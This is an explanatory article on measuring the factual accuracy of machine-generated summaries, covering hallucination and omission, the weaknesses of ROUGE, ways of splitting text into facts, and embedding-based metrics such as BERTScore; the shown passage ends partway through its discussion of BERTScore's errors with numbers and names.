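# Measuring the factual accuracy of machine-generated summaries by weighting source facts with contextual embeddings

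## How a summary can be wrong, and why counting shared words does not show it

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to condense a text into a shorter one that keeps its main information. Search engines use it at scale, and hospitals have begun to use it to draft summaries of patient records. Checking these summaries by hand takes time and money, so researchers have built metrics, which are programs that score summaries. The oldest metrics still in common use count the words that a generated summary shares with a human-written one. Others try to compare facts. *Fact-based Content Weighting for Evaluating Abstractive Summarisation* (Xu, Dušek and colleagues, 2020) introduced two of these, Corr-F and Corr-A. They weight each fact in the source document, the text being summarised, by how strongly a summary reflects it. They calculate these weights from contextual embeddings, the lists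 of numbers that a language model assigns to words in their context. A generated summary scores well when its weights resemble those of a human-written summary of the same document.

That is a lot of machinery, and the case for it rests on the ways in which summaries go wrong.

*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) distinguishes two ways that programs write summaries. An extractive method assembles a summary from passages of the source document, usually whole sentences, while an abstractive method may use words and phrases that the source does not contain, as a person writing an abstract would. Extraction is easier, and copying long chunks of text ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy, but only abstractive methods can paraphrase or generalise. Most research was extractive until the 2010s, when neural networks that read one sequence of words and write another made abstraction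 practical.

Abstractive summaries are harder to evaluate than extractive ones. A sentence copied from the source can mislead out of context but is seldom false, so with an extractive summary evaluators mainly have to check whether the program picked the right sentences. An abstractive program can write a fluent sentence that nothing in the source supports.

### An article and four summaries of it

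Take a short invented news item:

> Eastmere council voted on Tuesday to close the town's harbour bridge from March. Engineers found cracks in two of its piers last autumn, and the repairs will take six months. A free ferry will carry walkers across while the bridge is shut. Drivers face a 12-mile detour.

Suppose that the item is accurate, and that the bridge opened in 1931, which the item does not mention. Here are four possible summaries.

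| Summary | Faithful to the source? | Factual? | Keeps the main news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmere will close its harbour bridge in March for six months of repairs. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eastmere will close its harbour bridge in March for two months of repairs. | No | No | Partly |
| Eastmere will close its 1931 harbour bridge in March for six months of repairs. | No | Yes | Yes |
| A free ferry will carry walkers across Eastmere harbour from March. | Yes | Yes | No |

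A summary is faithful if it contains only what the source states or implies. It is factual if it is true of the world, whether or not the source contains the information. Faithful summaries are usually factual, and factual ones faithful, but a summary can be one without the other. The 1931 summary is factual but not faithful. If the council had misjudged the work and the repairs took eight months, the summary with "six months" would be faithful but false. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, point out that some researchers take the source itself as the standard of fact, which erases the difference. They distinguish the two, following Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*.

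Summary content that the source does not support is a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues sort hallucinations by where the material comes from. "Two months" is intrinsic because the article uses the number two for the piers, and the summary applies it to the repairs. "1931" is extrinsic because it comes from outside the article. Ji and colleagues instead call a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts the source and extrinsic when it cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source. The two definitions usually agree, but not always. One system in the study by Maynez and colleagues called the politician Zac Goldsmith a "former" candidate for mayor of London. This could not be confirmed or refuted from the article, so it is extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' definition, but Maynez and colleagues classed it as intrinsic because the system had built it from the article's own material.

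Researchers disagree about whether a true addition counts as a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept extrinsic content if it is factual and improves the summary; a good sports report, for instance, draws on knowledge of the game. Ji and colleagues note that most of the literature is warier, because nobody can verify the addition from the source. The cautious view is better for readers who have only the summary, since they cannot tell from it whether an addition is true. False additions were also far more common than true ones in 2020. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark up four systems' summaries of 500 articles, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

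The ferry summary has a different fault. The source supports every word of it, but a driver who relied on it would arrive at a closed bridge. This is an omission, an important source fact that the summary leaves out. The definition covers only important facts because every summary leaves something out. The faithful summary in the table drops the ferry and the detour, and few editors would object. Omissions are also hard to detect. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on finding them, explains that a hallucinated claim appears in the output, where someone can check it, but an omitted fact does not.

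Omissions can also be serious errors. Lin (2026) reports in *OmitEHR* that missing information is now the most common failure found in evaluations of machine-drafted clinical summaries. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* that in sensitive domains an omission can do as much harm as a falsehood. Accuracy and completeness can conflict. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had graduate students rate 180 summaries of patents, and some programs that wrote short summaries scored high on accuracy and low on coverage. These programs fabricated nothing but left out key claims.

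### Counting shared words

To score a summary automatically, evaluators usually compare it with another text, traditionally a reference summary that a person wrote for the same document. The standard method is ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), which counts the n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that the two summaries share. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

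Each version yields a precision, the shared items as a fraction of those in the generated summary, and a recall, the shared items as a fraction of those in the reference. Papers usually report F1, which combines them. For single words it reduces to

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in generated summary + words in reference).

Suppose the reference for the Eastmere article is "Eastmere will close its harbour bridge for six months", which has nine words. The false sentence "Eastmere will close its harbour bridge for two months" also has nine words and shares eight of them with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 16/18, or 0.89. The correct paraphrase "Half a year of repairs will shut the bridge in Eastmere" has eleven words and shares only "will", "bridge" and "Eastmere" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 6/20, or 0.30.

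| Generated summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmere will close its harbour bridge for two months. (false) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Half a year of repairs will shut the bridge in Eastmere. (true) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| A free ferry will carry walkers across Eastmere harbour from March. (true, omits the closure) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The false sentence scores much higher. ROUGE does just as badly on the last two rows, where a good paraphrase and a summary that misses the news altogether get the same score on all three versions.

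One word can make a sentence false while barely changing how many words it shares with the reference. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and its negation, which differ by the word "not" and share nearly everything else. Adding more references would help the paraphrase, since one of them might use "half a year" or "shut". But most datasets for abstractive summarisation have only one reference, as Xu and colleagues point out, and the false sentence would still share eight words with the existing reference however many correct ones were added.

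### XSum and three systems trained on it

The mismatch is worst where good summaries use few of the source's own words, as in XSum, a dataset designed to have such summaries. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, which contains 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each with a one-sentence summary. The summary is the article's introductory sentence, written by a journalist who is typically the article's author. Narayan and colleagues removed this sentence from the article and used it as the reference. The articles average 431 words and the summaries 23. About 36% of the words in the references do not occur in the article, compared with 17% in comparable sets from CNN and the Daily Mail. For word pairs, the XSum figure is 83%. Some of the new wording is paraphrase, and some of it gives information missing from the rest of the article,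 because the journalist wrote the sentence to open the story, not to condense it.

Three systems from this period return in the tests of Corr-F and Corr-A:

- PtGen, the pointer-generator network of See and colleagues, reads a text word by word and can either copy a word from the source or generate one from a fixed vocabulary.
- TConvS2S, by Narayan and colleagues, processes the text in overlapping windows of words, layer upon layer, with added information about the article's topic.
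- BertSumAbs, which Liu and Lapata (2019), in *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders*, built, reads with BERT, a language model pretrained on some 3.3 billion words, and writes with a newly trained network.

On the XSum test set, PtGen has a ROUGE-1 score of 29.7 out of 100, TConvS2S 31.9 and BertSumAbs 38.5. Large language models have since outperformed all three.

The Eastmere sentences were invented, but XSum provides real examples. In one article, Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for the 2016 London mayoral election. PtGen produced a summary in which a "Nigel Goldsmith", leader of the rival party UKIP, had already become mayor, and it scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1. ConvS2S, a simpler model without the topic information, produced one in which Zac Goldsmith had already been elected, and it scored 53.3. The TConvS2S summary (the one with the stray "former") was much closer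 to the truth, since it had Goldsmith chosen to stand, but it scored only 50.0. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L do rank TConvS2S above ConvS2S, and in the comparison by Maynez and colleagues, a correct summary from another system, built on BERT, scored highest, at 66.7. ROUGE often favours the better summary, but a high score does not show that a particular summary is true.

### How far ROUGE agrees with people

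To test a metric on more than single examples, researchers correlate its scores with human ratings. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely paired values follow a straight line. It ranges from −1, when one value falls steadily as the other rises, through 0, when there is no linear trend, to 1, when both rise steadily together. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's computed on ranks instead of values, so it depends only on how closely the two lists agree on the order of the items.

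For paired values *x* and *y* with means *x̄* and *ȳ*, Pearson's formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

Multiplying every *x* by the same positive number multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so r does not change. Two lists of scores can therefore have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1 even when one is ten times the other, as with (1, 2, 4) and (10, 20, 40).

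Maynez and colleagues computed Spearman correlations between ROUGE and their annotators' judgements of faithfulness. The correlation was 0.197 for ROUGE-1 and 0.162 for both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. For judgements of factuality, all three correlations were lower, between 0.095 and 0.125. These correlations are very weak, but they concern only hallucination, because the annotators had strict instructions to ignore every other aspect of quality.

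An experiment by Narayan and colleagues comes closer to testing omission. They wrote 100 questions from the reference summaries of 50 XSum articles, then asked people to answer them after reading only a system's summary. Readers of TConvS2S summaries got 46% right, and readers of PtGen summaries got 21%. Readers who saw only the article sentence with the best ROUGE score against the reference got 16%. On ROUGE-1 over the full test set, PtGen and the extracted sentences both scored about 30, and TConvS2S scored only two points higher. Choosing a sentence for its shared words did not ensure that it contained the information readers needed.

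More recent and broader evidence is mixed and gives ROUGE little support. Nguyen and colleagues tested 14 metrics on seven datasets and found that ROUGE-L agreed moderately with human ratings of news summaries, with a rank correlation of 0.55. On scientific papers, BLEU, another n-gram metric, had a correlation of −0.61 with ratings of accuracy, so less accurate summaries tended to score higher. That dataset covers only 17 papers, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. But a metric is a poor guide to a new kind of document if its agreement with readers can change sign from one kind to another.

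Shared words are thus a weak measure of whether the source document supports everything in the summary, and of whether the summary keeps everything important in the source. These are separate questions, and a metric meant to replace ROUGE has to address both.

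## What counts as one fact

A sentence can be partly right. "Eastmere will close its harbour bridge in March for two months of repairs" is correct about the bridge, the month and the repairs, but wrong about how long they will take. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported only some of the pieces. One verdict per sentence hides this, so fact-based metrics count smaller units, which vary between metrics.

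### Verbs and their arguments

Xu and colleagues define a fact as one verb together with its arguments, the phrases that specify who did what to whom, when and where. They find facts with a program for semantic role labelling (SRL), which picks out each verb in a sentence and labels its arguments. Their example, "The queen has tweeted her thanks to people who sent her 90th birthday messages ...", contains two facts, one for "tweeted" and one for "sent".

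| Label | Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V (the verb) | tweeted | sent |
| ARG0 (the doer) | the queen | people |
| R-ARG0 (a word referring back to the doer) | none | who |
| ARG1 (the thing tweeted or sent) | her thanks | her 90th birthday messages |
| ARG2 (the recipient) | to people who sent her 90th birthday messages on social media | none |
| ARGM-LOC (the place) | none | on social media |

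Fact 2 sits entirely inside one argument of fact 1. Xu and colleagues record this by building a tree. The root is the fact that covers the most words, here the fact about tweeting. They then replace any argument that contains another fact with that fact, and repeat the step further down. In this example, the fact about sending replaces the recipients of the tweet.

An argument that contains no other fact is a leaf. Xu and colleagues also count the verb as an argument, so fact 1 has three leaves ("the queen", "tweeted" and "her thanks") and fact 2 has five. Corr-F uses the two facts, and Corr-A uses the eight leaves.

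Even this example probably contains a labelling error. The program treated "her 90th birthday messages" as one phrase, as if the messages already belonged to the Queen. The natural reading is that people sent messages to her, so "her" would have its own label as the recipient.

### Triples, graphs and short sentences

Ben Goodrich and colleagues, who published one of the earliest fact-based metrics in 2019, used triples of subject, relation and object. "Mueller gave Mary a book yesterday in Berlin" becomes (Mueller, gave, a book). SRLScore, introduced in *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023), instead has seven slots for each verb, so it also records Mary, yesterday and Berlin. The slots are agent, negation, relation, patient, recipient, time and location.

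A meaning graph represents a whole sentence. The usual format is Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), in which nodes stand for concepts and labelled links for the relations between them. *FACTGRAPH* (Ribeiro, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where this helps. An article mentioned a report that Donald Trump had considered firing the special counsel Robert Mueller, but in the summary Trump said that he would fire him. Both graphs contain the firing, but the summary's graph lacks the "consider" node.

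FactGraph uses a neural network to process the graphs and the texts together and gives one verdict on the summary, without cutting the graphs into separate facts. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024) obtained countable facts by cutting each graph around its events and using a second program to turn the pieces back into sentences. From "Godfrey Elfwick recruited via Twitter to appear on World Have Your Say" they obtained one sentence in which Elfwick was recruited and another in which he will appear on the programme, but neither mentions Twitter.

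People can also mark facts by hand. In the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004, annotators write each fact in the reference summaries as a short sentence or phrase, called a summary content unit. They weight each unit by how many references contain it. Experts can instead mark factoids, a unit from work that Simone Teufel and Hans van Halteren published the same year.

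Min and colleagues define an atomic fact, also called an atomic claim, as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. Their program splits a text into sentences and prompts a large language model (LLM) to break each one into atomic facts.

Here is the Queen's sentence in each of these forms. The SRL row follows Xu and colleagues. Each of the other rows shows one reasonable split, and another annotator or program might split the sentence differently.

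| Unit | The sentence, split | Count |
|---|---|---|
| SRL fact | tweeted (the queen, her thanks, to people…); sent (people, messages, on social media) | 2 |
| Triple | (queen, tweeted, thanks); (people, sent, messages) | 2 |
| Meaning graph, cut by event | tweeting; thanking; sending | 3 |
| Summary content unit | The Queen thanked people for their messages. She did so in a tweet. The messages were for her 90th birthday. They came through social media. | 4 |
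| Atomic claim | The Queen tweeted. Her tweet gave thanks. She thanked people who had sent her messages. The messages were about her birthday. It was her 90th. People sent the messages on social media. | 6 |

### How the units compare

A useful unit covers all the information in the text. SRL facts do this only loosely. Every word of the Queen's sentence ends up in some argument, but her age has no verb, so it never becomes a separate fact. If a summary made it her 80th birthday, the error would be inside an otherwise correct argument. Triples lose more, since they have no slot for place, time or recipient. AMR keeps modifiers and negation but leaves out tense, so "has fired" and "will fire" get the same graph. Atomic claims can cover everything, though a particular program for extracting them may not. VeriScore, a successor to FActScore that extracts only claims it can verify, dropped a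 statement from a passage about the Russian Su-57 fighter about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

A checker should also be able to judge each unit alone. This is often hard with SRL facts, because the program copies phrases with their pronouns and because the text may not assert a nested fact. For example, "Trump considered firing Mueller" contains the nested fact "firing Mueller", but does not report that the firing happened. The tree helps by keeping the two facts together. Atomic claims are full sentences and do better, but they can still contain an unexplained "she" or "this event".

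Checking claims one at a time misses the links between them, even when each claim is clear. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that combined facts about different people with that name. Wikipedia supported every atomic fact in the paragraph, so it scored 100% on FActScore even though it would have misled readers.

Most of the units are sensitive to rewording. In the passive sentence "Mary was given a book by Mueller", the subject of the triple changes from Mueller to Mary. SRL labels usually stay the same in the passive, which is why SRLScore uses them, but they change when the verb does. "The Queen has tweeted her thanks for the messages on social media about her 90th birthday" keeps nearly all the content of the original, but it has one verb and therefore one fact. AMR handles this better because it maps the noun "thanks" and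 the verb "thank" to the same concept. Atomic claims have no fixed form, so comparing them takes a model that can recognise when two sentences have the same meaning.

The choice of unit also depends on how often the program that extracts it makes mistakes. The SRL tool that Xu and colleagues used had an F1 of 86.5 out of 100 on a standard test set. They avoided AMR because in 2020 its parsers, the programs that turn sentences into graphs, were far less accurate.

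That reason mostly no longer applies. Researchers score AMR parsers with Smatch. *Evaluation of Finetuned LLMs in AMR Parsing* (2025) explains that Smatch breaks each graph into small triples, looks for the best match between the parser's graph and a human-made one, and computes an F1 from the matching triples. When *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) reran released parsers on the standard test set, the best scored 0.845 and several others scored 0.81 to 0.84. Smatch and the SRL score count different things, so the comparison is rough, but the large gap is gone. The top parser, SPRING, is the one Ribeiro and colleagues used for FactGraph, so there has been little visible progress on this test since 2021. Two general-purpose LLMs without special training for the task did much worse.

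The parsers' high scores may overstate their accuracy. *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026) points out that the standard test set comes from newspapers and the web, where difficult constructions are rare, so the remaining errors seldom show. It measures those errors with GrAPES, a set of sentences chosen to test known parser failures. Counting facts also requires splitting each graph into parts. Nawrath and colleagues tried simple rules for this and concluded that they were probably too naive, because a graph can be split in countless ways and the right one depends on the sentence.

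LLMs can misjudge how finely to split a text. When Min and colleagues gave human experts atomic facts produced by InstructGPT, an early LLM, the experts split 18% of them further and merged 34%.

### A direct comparison

Nawrath and colleagues tested most of these units in the same way. They split reference summaries into units in several ways, then scored each generated summary by the share of units it contained, as judged by an entailment model, a program that estimates whether the truth of one text guarantees the truth of another. They compared these scores with human scores from the Pyramid method. The table gives the Pearson correlations for individual summaries on three datasets. PyrXSum has the shortest references, about 21 words on average.

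| Unit | PyrXSum | RealSumm | TAC09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content units written by people | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Units written by GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Triplets from SRL | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Units cut from AMR graphs | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Whole sentences | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

The SRL triplets differ slightly from Xu and colleagues' facts. They follow *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021), by Shiyue Zhang and Mohit Bansal, which splits each verb's arguments into several short sentences and so gets nine units from a text with four verbs.

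The human scores came from the hand-written units, and the entailment model had trained on units of that kind, so the hand-written units' lead over GPT-4's is probably too large. Among the automatic units, GPT-4's did clearly better on short summaries, the kind that XSum contains and Corr-F was tested on. On long summaries, splitting at full stops did as well as any other automatic method. The choice of unit also hardly mattered for ranking whole systems by average score, since every unit, even random runs of three to five words, had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.90.

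Three of the paper's authors also rated the units directly for a small sample of summaries. The GPT-4 units were about as good as the human ones, while the SRL and AMR units were significantly worse. The AMR units contained more invented content than the SRL units, which could come from the parser or from how the graphs were split into units.

### How splitting changes a score

FActScore is the percentage of a text's atomic facts that a trusted source supports. Every fact counts equally, so the score depends on how many facts the text is split into. The false Eastmere summary scores 0% as a single claim. Split into "Eastmere will close its harbour bridge in March" and "The repairs will take two months", it scores 50%. Split into five claims (the bridge's existence, its closure, the month, the reason and the length of the repairs), it scores 80%, with the same one error.

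In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models and split each biography into claims in seven ways. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%.

Most of that range comes from one method, which used a grammatical parser instead of an LLM to find the claims. It turned a mention of civil rights into the claim that rights are civil, and produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about the mathematician John Nash. Another model judged that only 86% of the parser's claims followed from their source sentences, against 94% to 98% for the other six methods. Those six gave average scores between 33.0% and 35.3%. The prompts that produced 20.2 and 43.5 claims had the same average,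 33.0%, so bad claims affected the scores far more than the number of claims did.

The parser also put ChatGPT slightly ahead of GPT-4 (36.8% to 35.6%), whereas the other six methods put GPT-4 ahead. The choice of method is less likely to reverse a large difference than a small one. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written by people with those of five recent LLMs, using four metrics that split text into claims of different sizes and check them against outside knowledge. All four metrics scored the human summaries higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the top-scoring LLM differed between metrics.

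Splitting can also change whether a checker reaches the right verdict. It can help because a checker may accept a compound claim when the evidence supports only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its checker tended to make this error when the splitter left a compound claim whole. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, looked for errors by comparing an LLM's answer with other answers it gave to the same question, and generally got better results from checking claims than from checking sentences.

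But other experiments found that splitting claims into smaller facts gave no gain, or made results worse. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small fact-checking model of that name, compared checking whole claims against a document with checking the two to four atomic facts inside each. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, while requiring two to four times as much computation.

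Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found that splitting texts into smaller claims can help a weak checker and hurt a strong one. They had GPT-4o-mini split texts with three published prompts, retrieved evidence for each piece, and compared checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts, for which guessing gives 50%. On claims from Wikipedia, the weak checker AlignScore rose from 54.8% without splitting to 56.9% with FActScore's prompt, while the stronger MiniCheck fell from 80.0% to 71.1%. They explain that smaller claims are easier to check, but each split can add an error and each piece needs its own search. A strong checker gains little from easier claims and is still affected by the errors.

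How finely the program splits the text also matters. On answers written by ChatGPT, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, FActScore's prompt made 8.7 claims per answer and cut balanced accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%. VeriScore's prompt made 5.1 claims and raised it to 67.3%. When Hu and colleagues had a model find and revise errors in the FActScore split, accuracy recovered to 67.0%, so most of the harm came from poor splitting rather than splitting itself. However, *CREDENCE* (2026) constructs a case in which repeated repair by an LLM makes the split worse. It also proves that, with a perfect parser, repair by fixed rules never increases the number of claims that still join two statements.

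Two more studies narrow down when splitting claims helps. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each piece came with its own matching evidence. Repeating the whole claim's evidence beside every piece gave almost no gain, and on another dataset, where the pieces were noisy, F1 fell by 0.07. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tested fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how, which broke short claims into fragments too vague to check. Letting the number and length of the pieces vary avoided this problem. Any metric that fits every sentence to the same frame could produce similarly vague fragments.

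Corr-F doesn't check claims, but splitting still affects its score because the metric computes a correlation across all the facts in the source document, with one fact per verb. A source sentence with four verbs therefore contributes four times as many values as a sentence with one verb, even if the one-verb sentence contains the main news.

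## What contextual embeddings compare, and what they miss

Once a program has split a source document into facts, it has to work out which of them a summary reflects. Summaries often use different words from their sources, so counting shared words would have the same problems as ROUGE. Corr-F and Corr-A, like several other metrics, compare contextual embeddings instead. This allows a paraphrase to score well, but a sentence on the same topic that gets the facts wrong can also score well.

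### From words to vectors

Early word embeddings gave each word one vector, a fixed list of numbers, for every sentence. "Close" had the same vector in "the council will close the bridge" and in "the ferry lands close to the bridge". BERT instead computes a new vector for each use of a word. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of rare words, and looks up a starting vector for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention replaces every token's vector with a weighted mix of all the tokens' vectors, and a further calculation transforms each result separately. Google trained BERT mainly to predict hidden words from the words around them, so words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar vectors.

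Suppose the vector for "close" starts as (1, 1), where the first number is high for words about shutting and the second for words about distance. (Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a readable meaning.) In "will close", a layer might mix 60% of this vector with 40% of the vector for "will", say (1, 0), which gives (1, 0.6). In "close to", it might instead mix in 40% of the vector for "to", say (0, 1), which gives "close" a different vector, (0.6, 1).

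To compare two vectors *a* and *b*, metrics usually take their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²).

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors don't affect it. If "shut" has the vector (1, 0.2), its cosine with the verb "close" is 1.12 / (1.02 × 1.17), or 0.94. Its cosine with the "close" that means "near" is 0.80 / (1.02 × 1.17), or 0.67.

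### One vector for a phrase

A fact contains several words, so comparing whole facts requires one vector per fact. The simplest method is to average the vectors of its words. Averaging loses word order and weakens the effect of any single word.

"The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake" contain the same words, so averaging fixed word vectors gives identical results for both. Contextual vectors differ slightly between the two sentences, so they capture some of the difference in meaning. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) builds hard tests for embedding models from such pairs. Its program turns a sentence into an AMR graph, swaps the biter and the bitten, and generates a new sentence from the altered graph.

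The second loss is easy to calculate if every word vector has length 1 and different words have a cosine of 0. If two phrases of *n* and *m* words share *k* words, and neither phrase repeats a word, the cosine between their average vectors is k / √(nm). For phrases of equal length, this equals the ROUGE-1 score, so the false Eastmere sentence ("two months" for "six months") again gets 8/9, or 0.89.

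Real embeddings improve on word counting because related words have a cosine well above 0, so "shut" can match "close". But "six" and "two" are also related. If their cosine is 0.8 and nothing else changes, the false sentence scores 8.8/9, or 0.98, which is higher than its ROUGE score.

### BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) compares token embeddings individually instead of averaging them. It computes the cosine similarity between every token in the reference and every token in the generated text, then matches each token to the most similar token in the other text. Two tokens may have the same match.

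- Recall is the average, over the reference tokens, of each one's highest cosine with any generated token.
- Precision is the average, over the generated tokens, of each one's highest cosine with any reference token.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Take the reference "council shuts bridge" and the generated text "town will close bridge", with invented similarities:

| | town | will | close | bridge |
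|---|---|---|---|---|
| **council** | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **shuts** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| **bridge** | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, so recall is their average, 0.85. The highest values in the columns are 0.70, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95, so precision is 0.76 and F1 is 0.80. ROUGE-1 would be only 0.29, because the texts share a single word. If the generated text said "open" instead of "close", "open" might still have a cosine of 0.80 with "shuts", because opposites appear in many of the same contexts. With the rest of the matrix unchanged, F1 would fall only to 0.78, although the sentence would mean the opposite.

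Zhang and colleagues add two optional steps. The first gives rare words more weight than common ones, based on how many reference sentences contain each word. This helped in some of their tests and made no difference in others. The second rescales the scores, because even unrelated sentences score well above 0. For each language and model, they paired a million sentences at random, took the average score *b*, and converted each raw score *s* to (s − b) / (1 − b). One English-to-German translation system had a raw F1 of 0.867 and a rescaled F1 of 0.656, which puts *b* at about 0.61. Two unrelated texts can therefore have a raw similarity of 0.6. Rescaling doesn't change how the metric ranks texts.

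BERTScore usually matches human judgement better than n-gram metrics do. On German-to-English translations, its rank correlation with human judgements of single sentences was 0.55, against 0.42 for BLEU. In a dataset of shortened texts, BERTScore recall correlated at 0.64 with ratings of how well the meaning was preserved, against 0.51 for ROUGE-L.

Zhang and colleagues also tested metrics on pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured AUC, the probability that a metric scores a random true paraphrase above a random false one (0.5 is chance). BERTScore reached 0.69, BLEU 0.53 and ROUGE-L 0.54. A BERT model trained on such examples reached 0.83, so training can make BERT more sensitive to word order than BERTScore's cosine similarities are.

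### The same topic or the same information

A metric's scores can match human judgments for the wrong reason. In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) examined what contributes to ROUGE and BERTScore scores. They treated both metrics as sets of weighted links between words. A ROUGE-1 link joins two copies of a word and has a weight of 1. A BERTScore link joins a word to its most similar counterpart and is weighted by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

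Deutsch and Roth used summaries from the 2008 and 2009 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), a US government-run evaluation of summarisation systems. In the 2008 set, 58 systems summarised 48 groups of about ten articles, and people wrote four reference summaries for each group. Experts had marked the Pyramid method's summary content units in all these summaries, so they could calculate how much of each metric's weight linked phrases marked with the same unit, meaning that they expressed the same information. Where ROUGE could link words in several ways, Deutsch and Roth chose the way that favoured it most.

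They also sorted the links into topic, which covered nouns, names, single verbs and similar keywords, and information, which covered verbs linked together with their subject, object or both.

| Share of matching weight, TAC 2008 | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Links between phrases with the same information, as marked by experts | 25% | 15% |
| Topic words | 70.6% | 57.9% |
| Stopwords such as "the" and "of" | 54.6% | 32.4% |
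| Verbs with their subjects or objects | 2.2% | 0.9% |

The last three rows overlap because "the bridge" is a noun phrase that contains a stopword. On CNN and Daily Mail news summaries, BERTScore's figures were 59.2% for topic and 3.2% for information.

The 15% figure makes BERTScore look worse than it is. ROUGE ignores a word with no copy in the other text, but BERTScore always links it to something, and even unrelated words have a cosine above 0, so much of the remaining 85% may be a background score that barely affects which summary scores higher. A poor summary also shares little information with the reference, so no metric could find many links of the right kind. The verb tuples also leave out facts expressed without a verb. Deutsch and Roth give "the Turkish journalist" as an example, though they doubt that adding more categories would change the result much.

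Their other tests do not depend on these shares. BERTScore had a correlation of 0.74 with ROUGE-1 but only 0.59 with human-assigned Pyramid scores. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and the Pyramid scores was also 0.59. Ten other metrics, including MoverScore, which also uses contextual embeddings, agreed more with ROUGE-1 than with the Pyramid scores. Deutsch and Roth call this strong but indirect evidence. When they scored summaries only on the words in noun phrases, the scores had a correlation across systems of 0.79 with human ratings of how well the summaries met the request, compared with 0.80 for full ROUGE. A system that covers the right topics usually covers more of the right facts too, so a metric that mostly measures topic can still rank systems well.

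Deutsch and Roth did not test Corr-F or Corr-A. These metrics compare units made up of a verb and its arguments, which are closer to the information category than single words, but they still rely on embedding similarity. Topic similarity helps somewhat in deciding which source facts a summary covers. For example, a summary about the bridge closure should be closer to the source fact about the closure than to the one about the ferry. But topic similarity does little to show whether the summary reports the fact correctly, because "two months of repairs" and "six months of repairs" are both about the repairs.

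### Negation, numbers and names

Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in their own metric, BERTScore. They ranked 560 pairs of reference and machine translations from most to least similar, once by human judgement and once by BERTScore. One translation changed job seekers' lack of German into a lack of English. People ranked it 558th, and BERTScore ranked it 131st. Another replaced Monday with Tuesday, and people ranked it 413th while BERTScore ranked it 135th. BERTScore also ranked a correct conversion too low. The reference gave a man's height as 5ft 11in and the translation gave it as 1.80 metres. People ranked that pair 124th, and BERTScore ranked it 551st.

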